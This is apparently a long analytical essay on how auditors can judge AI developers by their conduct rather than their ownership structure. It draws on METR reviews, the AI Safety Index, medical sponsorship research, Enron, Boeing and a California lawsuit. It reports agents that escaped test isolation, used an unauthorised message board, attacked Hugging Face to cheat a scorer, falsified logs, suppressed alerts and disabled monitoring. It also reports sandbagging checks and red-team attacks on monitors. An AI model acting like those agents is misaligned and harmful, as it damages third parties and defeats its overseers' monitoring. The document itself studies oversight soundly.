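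- Nobody had seen the model deliberately do badly in tests at any point in training.
- Anthropic knew of nothing else that researchers would consider essential for judging the model's dangerous abilities.

Each item is a claim about what the company did or knew, and could be false. METR asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. It also asked to interview employees who hadn't yet seen them. Anthropic posted a call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time of publication METR had managed only one interview. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one employee can't confirm much about a company of that size.

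METR's follow-up questions achieved more. Anthropic first said that training put negligible pressure on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. There is no sign that anyone lied. In a large company, the person who fills in a form may not know what another team did. A year later, Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, listed pressure on the chain of thought among the topics covered in the company's report, along with agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources.

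Readers can't check Anthropic's answers to the checklist because METR was unable to publish them. METR also couldn't verify the company's estimates of the compute used in training.

METR asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 4.6. Some of the answers reassured METR. Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. It told METR that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks but that staff had then done a basic check of those by hand, and METR downgraded its concern. Anthropic also disclosed that its tests of whether the model could complete a harmful side task unnoticed had methodological problems, and that the model was probably less capable than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more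 inclined to expect undiscovered faults in Anthropic's other experiments.

METR also recommended that Anthropic expand its monitoring of its programming tool, Claude Code, from 10% to nearly 100%. The 10% figure may be the most useful detail in the review for an audit of conduct, because it shows how much Anthropic was actually monitoring.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), discussed earlier, shows why an auditor should compare public statements with the underlying records. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. It reported that none of them believed the model met the threshold. According to the review, five employees had at first given answers that implied more risk. Anthropic contacted them to clarify, and four then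 gave the reassuring answer. The fifth never directly answered the question, and in its original review METR objected that Anthropic had counted the missing response as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

The form also favoured reassuring results, because its lowest option was "less than 50%", so an employee who put the chance at 40% counted as a no. METR had no reason to think Anthropic had put heavy pressure on the five employees, but it had seen only summaries of its conversations with them.

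METR still agreed that the risk was very low, relying partly on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The company's conclusion about the model was probably right, but METR considered the company's evidence for it inadequate. An auditor of conduct should report both facts. A company that reasons this way about a more capable model may reach the wrong conclusion.

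Anthropic had the right to veto either of the 2026 reviews but did not. It had let METR say publicly that the work was under way, so people would have noticed if a review never appeared.

The reviews covered only what METR had agreed to read, which excluded the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. In August, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automatic filter), and retroactively revised its assessment of one category of chemical and biological risk for the worse. A review of the R&D section had little chance of finding such a gap.

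By testing a control directly, an auditor can find faults that are not recorded in any document. In March 2026, METR announced that a member of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it announced a similar exercise at OpenAI by one employee each from METR and Redwood Research. These exercises show whether a monitor can catch misbehaviour, but an auditor still has to check whether staff act on its alerts.

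### Four companies in one report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. All four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought. They also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments during the assessment period, from mid-February to mid-March, but couldn't have made them highly robust against the companies' countermeasures.

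METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but had no right to approve the public report. They saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

METR acknowledges that it made compromises. Any company could leave without announcement before approving its information, and could remove or anonymise that information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

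Several of these choices are defensible, since a fair auditor shouldn't publish an accusation that the evidence doesn't support. But because companies could withdraw quietly, readers can't tell whether a fifth took part and then left. The four that stayed may also have been the ones that expected to look acceptable.

The report contains some evidence about the companies' conduct, because an agent's opportunity to misbehave depends on how closely its developer watches it. But its main conclusion is about all four companies together. An auditor of Meta could use the report to decide which risks to examine, although they would struggle to use it to show that Meta monitors its agents better or worse than Google does.

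### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Those that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it.

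The investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. During their six days on site, they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They could request data but couldn't take it directly from OpenAI's systems. They also couldn't question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated after the incident.

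The AI agents that did most of the analysis produced well over a thousand pages, which the investigators could only spot-check. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, which also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the incident. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have caught it.

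They did use sampling to check whether their data was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. For comparison, tracing all 100 messages would put the missing share below about 3% under the sampling formula.

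The investigators also found that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. The cases they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they couldn't rule out more successful tampering. An auditor therefore has to consider that the system under test may have altered the logs, even if everyone at the company is honest.

The investigation revealed much less about OpenAI than about its agents. Its seven questions covered the models, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, and the design of the test. It didn't examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how good OpenAI's own investigation was, or what repairs the company planned. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report on the incident before it was published, and didn't check its claims.

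Some facts about the company emerged anyway. OpenAI had intended to isolate the tests, but the isolation failed. It had also deliberately turned off its filters for hacking requests, which is understandable in a test of hacking but meant relying more on the other safeguards. After the attack, it was fairly open with the investigators, inviting them back twice and giving them broader data when they pointed out gaps.

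OpenAI has said publicly that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. An auditor of conduct would have started by asking when staff first noticed this, whom they told, who approved the July tests, and whether anyone objected. The answers would be in emails, incident tickets and approval records, which agents' transcripts can't replace. This investigation therefore neither supports nor refutes California's claim that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety.

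According to The Decoder, METR wants a broader inquiry to establish which safeguards were active, whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned measures would fix the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

### Checks from public records

Outsiders can test some promises without any access. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies that had made the White House commitments, using documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. A company earned a point for each of the 30 questions on which its documents showed it had done what it promised. The average score was 53% overall and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

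A zero in this study means the researchers found too little public evidence that a company kept a commitment. It doesn't prove a breach. A company might protect its weights very well and say nothing about it for security reasons, and most of the commitments didn't require publication. The researchers also excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company largely controlled its own score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some commitments fit some companies poorly, since a few signatories largely don't develop models. The study is best read as a measure of how much companies can show. An auditor with access could use the zeros to decide which records to request.

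A more precise promise is easier to check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies committed to publishing safety frameworks. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), which relies on an earlier count, reports that eight of them hadn't done so. Anyone can check whether a company has published a framework without access to the company, and a company wrongly accused can refute the charge by pointing to its framework.

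Campaigners' lists need more care. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees* compares statements by AI companies and their leaders with what they later said or did. One entry contrasts a statement that Anthropic wouldn't work to advance the state of the art with its release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which the company advertised as raising the industry's bar. An auditor could test this after finding out who made the original statement, how it was worded, and whether it was a promise. Another entry contrasts Sam Altman's warning that AI could mean "lights out for all of us" with his later, milder predictions, but changing a prediction doesn't break a commitment. ControlAI doesn't explain how it chose the entries, so the list is useful for finding leads but not for estimating how often companies break their word.

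### The case for auditing conduct

The simplest argument for examining conduct is that it is more directly linked to harm than ownership is. If staff skip a test, a dangerous ability may go unnoticed no matter who owns the company. Anthropic's monitoring covered 10% of Claude Code use, leaving the rest unmonitored, and that gap would have been the same under any board.

An audit of conduct can also clear a company whose structure looks bad. The head of safety at the invented developer can't do much about her shares or her reporting line. But if an auditor sampled 60 waivers from a complete list and found a sound, recorded reason for each, she and the company would earn some trust. A review of structure couldn't give them that trust, because her conflict of interest would still exist.

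A company can also refute findings about its conduct. If an auditor reports that twelve tests are missing, the company can produce the logs, whereas a head of safety cannot disprove a suggestion that her shares affected her judgement. METR's complaint about the survey concerned conduct. Anyone with the sixteen responses could check it, and Anthropic could fix the sentence without admitting to a bad motive.

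The most obvious weakness is that by the time an auditor has a record to examine, the company has made its decision and the model may already be in use. METR finished its March review after the public had been using Opus 4.6 for weeks. An auditor can reduce the delay by examining each release before the company approves the next one. Skipped tests also tend to come before the harm they might have prevented, so finding them is still useful. But examining past conduct doesn't help much if the first serious failure is also the worst, when the auditor would have done better to object to the structure beforehand.

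A clean history is also weak evidence about rare disasters. If a company has made twenty releases without a catastrophe, the true rate could still be as high as about 14% per release under the sampling formula, which nobody would accept. Auditors can respond by counting more frequent events, such as near misses, waived tests and ignored alerts. In its 2025 review, METR similarly recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents, so that its claims to have found nothing concerning would be more convincing. Near misses are only a partial substitute, because a new kind of failure may occur without a smaller version happening first.

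An audit that counted only broken promises would favor a company that promised nothing definite over one that promised forty tests and ran thirty-nine. The auditor can avoid this by reporting how many promises were too vague to test and by including criteria that the company didn't write. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them. If a company replaces a precise promise with a vague one after a bad audit, the next auditor should report the change.

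A remaining problem is that the company controls its own records. It can choose not to log a decision, or can settle it in conversation. If the framework requires a record, the auditor can report its absence as a breach without knowing what it would have contained. Other evidence, such as computing bills, the memories of former staff, and outsiders' records, is harder for a company to shape. In the July incident, Hugging Face gave its own date for cutting off the agents' access, and OpenAI's transcripts matched it. A contract signed well before the audit can also require the company to keep certain records.

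None of this would have uncovered the classifier gap at Anthropic sooner if no one had written anything about it. To find a fault the company hasn't noticed, the auditor has to run the control and see whether it works.

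## Whether company structure predicts conduct

Auditors can't examine every decision a developer makes, so they may use its ownership, pay and reporting lines to decide where to look. This works only if conflicts of interest and bad decisions tend to occur together. Researchers in medicine and corporate finance have tested versions of that assumption on large samples, with different results. In AI there are only about nine companies to compare, and most of the evidence comes from individual cases.

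### Funding and results in medicine

The best evidence for looking at funding comes from research on drugs and medical devices. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh and colleagues, 2017), a review for the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared manufacturer-sponsored studies with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* summarises an earlier version of the review, which also found that sponsored studies were less likely to detect harms, but in the 2017 update that difference was too uncertain to rely on.

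Poor methods don't seem to explain the gap. On the standard checks for bias, the sponsored studies did about as well as the others, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who had received the treatment. Someone who audited only the methods would have passed them. A sponsor can still influence a result by comparing its drug with a weak alternative or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. The gap could also have an innocent explanation, since companies mostly pay for large trials of drugs they already have reason to think will work.

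*Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a much smaller study, shows the same pattern in reviews of how artificially sweetened drinks affect weight. Three of the four reviews sponsored by sweetener companies reported favourable results, compared with one of the 23 that had no industry sponsor or disclosed no funding. Yet most reviews in both groups had a high risk of bias, so checking their methods wouldn't have distinguished the two groups. With only four sponsored reviews, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

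The degree of a sponsor's involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with some industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials that industry alone funded and 80% of those it co-funded. They also favoured the sponsor in 93% of the trials that only industry staff analysed and 87% of the rest, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. This evidence is weak, but it fits the idea that sponsors have more influence over which trials are run than over how the results are analysed.

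The invented release described earlier has the same weakness. Staff ran each of the twenty-eight tests properly, and an expert who repeated them would have found nothing wrong. The problem was the twelve tests they left out. A developer also chooses which tests to run, how hard to push the model and which results to publish, so the medical findings are a good reason to examine those choices closely.

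Medical studies of sponsorship don't show how large its effect on reported results is in AI. Every AI developer pays for its own tests, so there is no unsponsored group for comparison. The medical studies also observed sponsorship without assigning it at random. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat did use random assignment. It is therefore better evidence that financial arrangements can change what people report, although it concerned auditors' pay and not the ownership of the plants.

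### Ratings that predicted little

If conflicts of interest affect decisions, one might expect well-governed companies to have fewer scandals. Several firms sell ratings on roughly that basis. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010), in *Rating the Ratings*, tested whether such ratings are useful to shareholders. According to IR Impact's *Rating the ratings* (2008), they compared ratings that four firms had issued in 2005 with what happened to the rated companies through 2007. These outcomes included corrections to published accounts and shareholder lawsuits.

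The ratings predicted these outcomes too weakly to support the rating firms' claims. Larcker said the correlations the researchers did find were very small and "did not appear to be useful", according to Stanford Graduate School of Business' *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings?*. One of the firms, RiskMetrics, also advised shareholders how to vote, but its ratings had little or no relation to that advice. Gow's message to the rating firms' clients was "Don't pay for this stuff", Gwynne reports in *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*. Gow also thought companies should question whether it was worth trying to raise their ratings.

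This result is compatible with the medical one. Lundh and colleagues studied one interest, the manufacturer's money, and the kind of decision it was most likely to affect. A governance rating combines many features of a company into a single grade, which is then used to predict events with dozens of causes. Even if one feature strongly affects one type of decision, the combined grade may hide that effect. Large listed companies also have to follow many of the same rules, so their remaining differences may be too small to matter much.

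An auditor of an AI developer should therefore be wary of any overall governance score, including Stelling and colleagues' scores for safety frameworks. The share that a head of safety would lose by delaying a release is a better guide to how the company will handle that release than its average score across twenty governance criteria.

### Enron and Boeing

The energy company Enron is the usual example of how a well-designed board can fail. Most of its directors came from outside the company, a former dean of Stanford's business school chaired its audit committee, and in 2000 *Chief Executive* magazine ranked the board among the best in the United States. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts in outside partnerships.

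Enron is strong evidence against relying on checklists to audit a company's structure, but much weaker evidence against examining structure at all. A US Senate subcommittee reported in 2002 that Enron's board had waived the company's code of conduct so that the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, could run partnerships that did business with Enron. This put him on both sides of the same deals, a serious conflict of interest that the directors had approved and that was on record. A checklist of independent directors and committees would have missed it, but an auditor who traced one large transaction and asked what each person stood to gain would have had a good chance of finding it.

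In February 2024, a panel of experts convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) under a 2020 law reported on Boeing's safety culture. The panel had read more than 4,000 pages of documents and drawn on more than 250 interviews. It found that senior managers and other staff had very different impressions of that culture. Boeing had changed the reporting lines of employees who approve designs on the FAA's behalf to make interference harder, but the panel concluded that managers could still retaliate against these employees, for example through decisions on pay.

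On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Investigators later found that bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing. After the accident, the FAA's own inspectors spent six weeks auditing production at Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems. *The New York Times* reported that Boeing failed 33 of 89 checks, and that mechanics at Spirit had used a hotel key card to test a door seal.

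The expert panel could explain why an employee might keep quiet about a fault, but its work wouldn't have led anyone to the missing bolts. The FAA's inspectors found specific procedures that staff hadn't followed, but didn't establish why people had come to accept this. The two sets of findings fit together well, but they aren't a successful prediction, because the panel started after the two fatal 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 and published its report after the door panel blew out.

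### Four companies weaken the same pledge

The clearest comparison among AI developers is how they have treated a promise several of them made to pause if their models became too dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy and dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the new version, the company would consider pausing, depending partly on what its competitors were doing. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or voided their pause commitments.

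These four companies have very different structures. Trustees who own no shares in Anthropic elect most of its directors. A nonprofit controls OpenAI, Google DeepMind is part of a large listed company, and one founder holds most of the votes at Meta. If structure largely determined whether a company kept a difficult promise, at least one should have behaved differently. Competition is a more likely explanation for their similar conduct, because all four face it.

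The comparison unfairly favours the companies with the fewest commitments. Anthropic could abandon a strong promise only because it had made one. The Index describes Anthropic's framework, even after the change, as the most detailed of the five published by the graded companies, so the company may still be more careful than its rivals. Its structure may deserve credit for the original promise, even though it didn't stop the company from abandoning that promise.

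Anthropic's trustees may also have agreed with the change. Under the previous policy, the board had to approve revisions in consultation with the trust. A trustee could reasonably think that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies would take the lead and the world would be no safer. One of the Index's reviewers disagreed, saying that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". Without settling that argument, an auditor can ask for records of what the trustees were told, whether anyone objected and how long they had to consider the change. Those records would show whether the trust acted as a check on the decision or was only informed of it.

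Meta rose from sixth to fourth place in the Index between winter 2025 and summer 2026. Reviewers linked a change of leadership to the company's greater attention to the risks of advanced AI. Nothing in the Index suggests that a new ownership structure was responsible, so the people in charge may have mattered more than the company's structure.

xAI became a benefit corporation in April 2023 and gave up that status in May 2024. According to the Index, it continued to describe itself in court as a benefit corporation for about another year. It has since fallen from fourth to seventh in the Index's ranking, and it received a failing grade for current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its Grok model to produce sexual images of minors. This sequence is what one would expect if structure affects conduct, but a management that cared less about safety might have dropped the legal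 status and neglected the safeguards without one causing the other.

### OpenAI under conditions

OpenAI's structure has faced more outside pressure than any other developer's. The board's failed attempt to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023 showed that a board's formal independence doesn't guarantee that its decisions will stand. The attorneys general of California and Delaware knew this history when OpenAI asked to restructure two years later.

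The attorneys general let OpenAI's restructuring go ahead in October 2025 on conditions. On safety and security, the for-profit company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit had to keep its safety committee, which can halt a release, and the committee's chair couldn't also be a director of the for-profit. OpenAI also agreed to tell the attorneys general about major changes to its governance. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a POLITICO report, describes California's part as a binding agreement and mentions an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security.

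OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face nine months later. Bonta opened an investigation in September 2026 and sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the suit names both the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the for-profit OpenAI Group, and that no court has tested its allegations. The state claims that OpenAI told the public its experiments were under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up profits from practices he calls risky.

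Bonta blames the attack on OpenAI's internal culture, but his office's more specific claim is about conduct. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the office alleges that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state could probably prove this from approval records and incident reports without showing why anyone at OpenAI made those choices, so a verdict in its favor may reveal little about whether the company's structure was at fault.

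According to the Associated Press, OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to target OpenAI alone for a problem that all the major AI developers have found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. His reply is partly convincing, because if companies with other structures have had similar failures, OpenAI's structure is less likely to be the main cause. But the reply doesn't address the claim that OpenAI misled the public, since a company can face the same technical problem as its rivals and still describe it less honestly.

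The two sides also disagree about how open OpenAI has been with the state. The complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office. OpenAI was fairly open with the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, but it had invited them and had less to fear from them than from a prosecutor.

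The conditions of October 2025 didn't prevent the attack. However, the agents came from experimental models in an internal test, and a committee's power to halt a release wouldn't necessarily give it a say over such a test. The conditions may have been reasonable but aimed at the later stage of release. If the safety committee knew that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and did nothing, that would be much stronger evidence against the arrangement. The committee's minutes for May to July would probably show what it knew and did, and the lawsuit may make them public.

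OpenAI's next major decision, by contrast, was to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, Reuters reported in September 2026, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. According to the report, the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The delay was probably expensive, so it is evidence that OpenAI can act against its commercial interest, at least in the months after a public disaster and during a state investigation.

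The delay isn't yet evidence that the structure works, because the report attributes the decision to OpenAI as a whole. If the Foundation's committee ordered the delay over management's objections, the structure did what the attorneys general intended. If the chief executive made the decision himself, he could decide differently next time. Mowshowitz (thezvi) notes in *AI #197* that OpenAI's latest model by December was GPT-6.2 Astra. An auditor should compare its test results with the earlier model's, under the same criteria, to see whether OpenAI fixed the fault or accepted more of it in the later model.

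### Counting incidents

OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google have all disclosed incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to other people's systems. Anthropic said in July 2026 that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. California counts at least 80 incidents for OpenAI. Taken at face value, these counts make OpenAI look far worse than Anthropic.

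The number of incidents a company reports depends on how many occurred, what share it noticed and what share of those it disclosed. Suppose one company has 100 incidents and notices 80% of them, while another has 200 and notices 10%. If both disclose everything they notice, the first reports 80 and the second reports 20, so the second looks safer even though it had twice as many incidents.

Good monitoring can make a company look reckless. Structure may add to the distortion, because an independent safety team with enough staff should find and report more incidents than a weak one. A simple count could then link better structures to worse conduct. Bad monitoring can make a company look more careful than it is. Associated Press reports that, according to Bonta, OpenAI disclosed in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If so, OpenAI's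 own figure might also be too low.

The companies may also define incidents differently, with one counting attempted break-ins and another only successful ones. They run different numbers of agents, and a company whose models can't hack will have no hacking incidents, whatever its structure. To compare the counts, an auditor would need at least a common definition, the number of agent runs and a test of how often each company's monitors catch a planted violation.

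Reports from outsiders avoid part of this problem. The Vanguard USA mentions that Cohere, another AI company, said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 model tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. Cohere's finding didn't depend on Alibaba's monitoring. But Cohere competes with Alibaba, so an auditor should ask for the test logs.

### The AI Safety Index

The Index, published in July 2026, is the broadest attempt to grade developers on both structure and conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies in six areas using 37 indicators. They relied mostly on public documents, press reports and a survey of the companies. The table shows their grades for governance and four other areas. It omits existential safety, which adds little to the comparison because no company scored above D+.

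| Company | Legal structure | Governance | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation with a trust | B | C+ | B- | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit | C | C+ | C | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a for-profit company | C- | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Meta | For-profit | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | D+ |
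| Alibaba Cloud | For-profit | D- | F | C- | D- | D |
| Z.ai | For-profit | F | F | C- | D- | D |
| xAI | For-profit, owned by SpaceX | F | D- | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | For-profit | F | F | D- | F | D- |
| Mistral | For-profit | F | F | F | F | D- |

The companies rank in a similar order in each column. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. It is 0.83 between governance and current harms, and 0.93 between governance and information sharing. The two companies with unusual structures, Anthropic and OpenAI, also have the two highest overall scores. If the nine companies were ranked at random, this would happen one time in 36.

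Most of this agreement comes from the gap between the three leaders and everyone else. Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the correlation between grades for governance and current harms falls to 0.35. Z.ai failed on governance but got a C- for current harms, while Meta got a D+ for governance and a D- for current harms. The leaders' grades don't closely match their structures either. All three got a C+ for risk assessment, which covers the dangerous capabilities a company tests for and how outsiders check the work, even though one of them is an ordinary for-profit business.

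The governance grade mixes structure with conduct. Only one of its four indicators covers a company's legal form and mandate. The other three cover whistleblowing, including one on how the company has treated people who raised concerns. Google DeepMind and Mistral have the same entry for legal structure, "For-profit company", but one got C- and the other F. The grade for current harms also combines models' scores on safety tests with factors such as user privacy, military work and the company's response to incidents.

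The shared panel weakens the comparison further. Experts who had just read that Anthropic has an independent trust may have graded its tests more generously without noticing. Not every expert graded every area, which helps a little, but the Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the correlation holds when one group grades governance and another grades harms. The experts could also give each indicator whatever weight they liked.

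Disclosure may be raising several grades, because a company that publishes more gives the experts more to reward in every area. The five companies that answered the institute's survey have the five highest overall scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) names the four that didn't as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Careful companies may be more willing to answer questions, but answering the survey is also one of the ten indicators for information sharing, so part of the pattern results from the scoring method.

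Mistral has objected that the framework doesn't suit its way of developing AI, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. It releases open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection has some merit because some safeguards that a company can apply on its own servers are useless once other people run the model. But the objection doesn't excuse the lack of a published safety framework, which an open developer can write as easily as a closed one.

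Evidence from a different set of assessors would be more independent. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, December 2026) describes a tracker of how leading models behave as autonomous agents. It found large differences between models, and open ones did worst. This roughly matches the Index, where most of the developers known for open models are near the bottom. But openness itself may make models behave worse in such tests, in which case the result would be the same even if Mistral had a governance trust like Anthropic's.

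### Policies and records on whistleblowing

The Index separates written policy from experience most clearly on whistleblowing. The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, such as whether it lets staff report anonymously and forbids retaliation. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored above 1.

The companies' records don't follow the same order. Meta has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Two Google employees brought retaliation claims in Britain. A judge dismissed one employee's claims, and Google disputes the other's. The Index found no reported cases at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which have the weakest policies or none that anyone could find.

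This pattern is much more likely to arise because people at companies without reporting channels rarely complain, or because nobody hears about it when they do, than because better policies produce more retaliation. Company size and press attention probably matter as well. The institute's reviewers disagreed about how to treat the lack of known complaints. Some thought there was too little to grade, while others noted that the companies at least had no documented failures.

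Anthropic has the highest policy score and no publicly known case since mid-2025, which is mildly encouraging. OpenAI's example shows why an auditor has to look further. The company's policy scored full marks for listing and forbidding acts of retaliation, and a few months after the Index appeared, it dismissed three safety researchers in circumstances that remain in dispute. An auditor can examine those dismissals against the written policy, but the policy can't settle whether they were fair.

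### What the Index missed and what it caught

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, about five weeks before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack is a small test of its grades. OpenAI, the company involved in the attack, had ranked second of nine on governance. The governance grades would therefore have been a poor guide to which company would have the year's most serious known incident.

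That is only one event, and it isn't a fair way to judge governance in general. OpenAI had some of the most capable models and ran tens of thousands of agents in the test, so it had far more opportunity for a failure of this kind than Mistral did. Weak governance may still raise the risk from a given model, even if the best-governed companies happen to build the most dangerous models.

A finding about OpenAI's conduct came closer to anticipating the attack. The Index reported that OpenAI's external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", and it recommended that the company assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Both points concerned the stage before release, when the attack began. This is limited evidence, because the experts listed many gaps at many companies and some were bound to look prophetic later. The attack also began in a test of hacking skill,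 not in everyday internal use. OpenAI was the only company that had disclosed how its external testing related to internal use, so its rivals may have had the same gap without disclosing it.

### Too few companies, chosen structures

So few companies build advanced AI that it would be hard to tell whether structure predicts conduct even if conduct were graded perfectly. With nine companies, a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be unlikely to have arisen by chance, and only two of the nine have a structure designed to put safety ahead of profit. A single scandal or change of chief executive could reverse the result. More editions of the Index will add limited new evidence because they grade mostly the same companies again.

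The companies also chose their own structures. Anthropic's founders set up the trust because they already worried about dangerous AI, and the same worry presumably affects how they test models. The company might have behaved much the same if it had been an ordinary corporation. The trust could still be valuable if the founders later change their minds or leave, but a record from the years when they were in charge and committed to safety can't show whether it would be.

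OpenAI is slightly more informative here because two attorneys general imposed part of its structure. An auditor could compare its release decisions before and after October 2025, but any difference might have other causes. Its models also became much more capable over the same period, and after July 2026 the whole company was responding to the Hugging Face attack.

Changes in structure inside one company would be a better test. Suppose the invented developer stops paying its head of safety in shares and has her report to the board. An auditor could compare releases before and after the change on how many required tests staff skipped, how long testing took and how often she asked for a delay. The models would still differ between releases, but the founders, the industry and most of the staff would be the same. If several developers made such changes at different times, a consistent drop in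 skipped tests would be fairly good evidence that structure affects conduct.

Before opening the records, the auditor should write down what the company's structure leads them to expect. For the invented developer, they might predict that testing gets shorter when the head of product has promised customers a date. If the logs show full testing before every promised date, the auditor should give the conflict of interest a lower grade at the next audit and keep the failed prediction on file with the successful ones.

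## When the model and the company are hard to see into

An auditor can compare a company's structure with its conduct only after finding out what the company did. Often the auditor can't find out, and theorists of management and regulation were studying that problem long before AI developers existed.

### Controlling work that is hard to measure

Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, considers when managers should supervise work and when they should measure its results. Supervision works if the manager knows which steps lead to the right result. In a tin-can factory, a manager who sees every worker and machine follow the correct steps knows that the cans are good without inspecting them. Measuring results works if good results are easy to recognise. Nobody can write rules for choosing dresses that will sell, but a boutique's owner can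 compare its buyers by their sales, profit margins and markdowns.

Neither method works in a corporate research laboratory, because no set of rules leads reliably to a discovery, and a discovery's importance may not be clear for decades. According to Ouchi, the laboratory relies on choosing people whose long training has given them the right values. It reinforces those values with rituals such as tough seminars and publication in journals.

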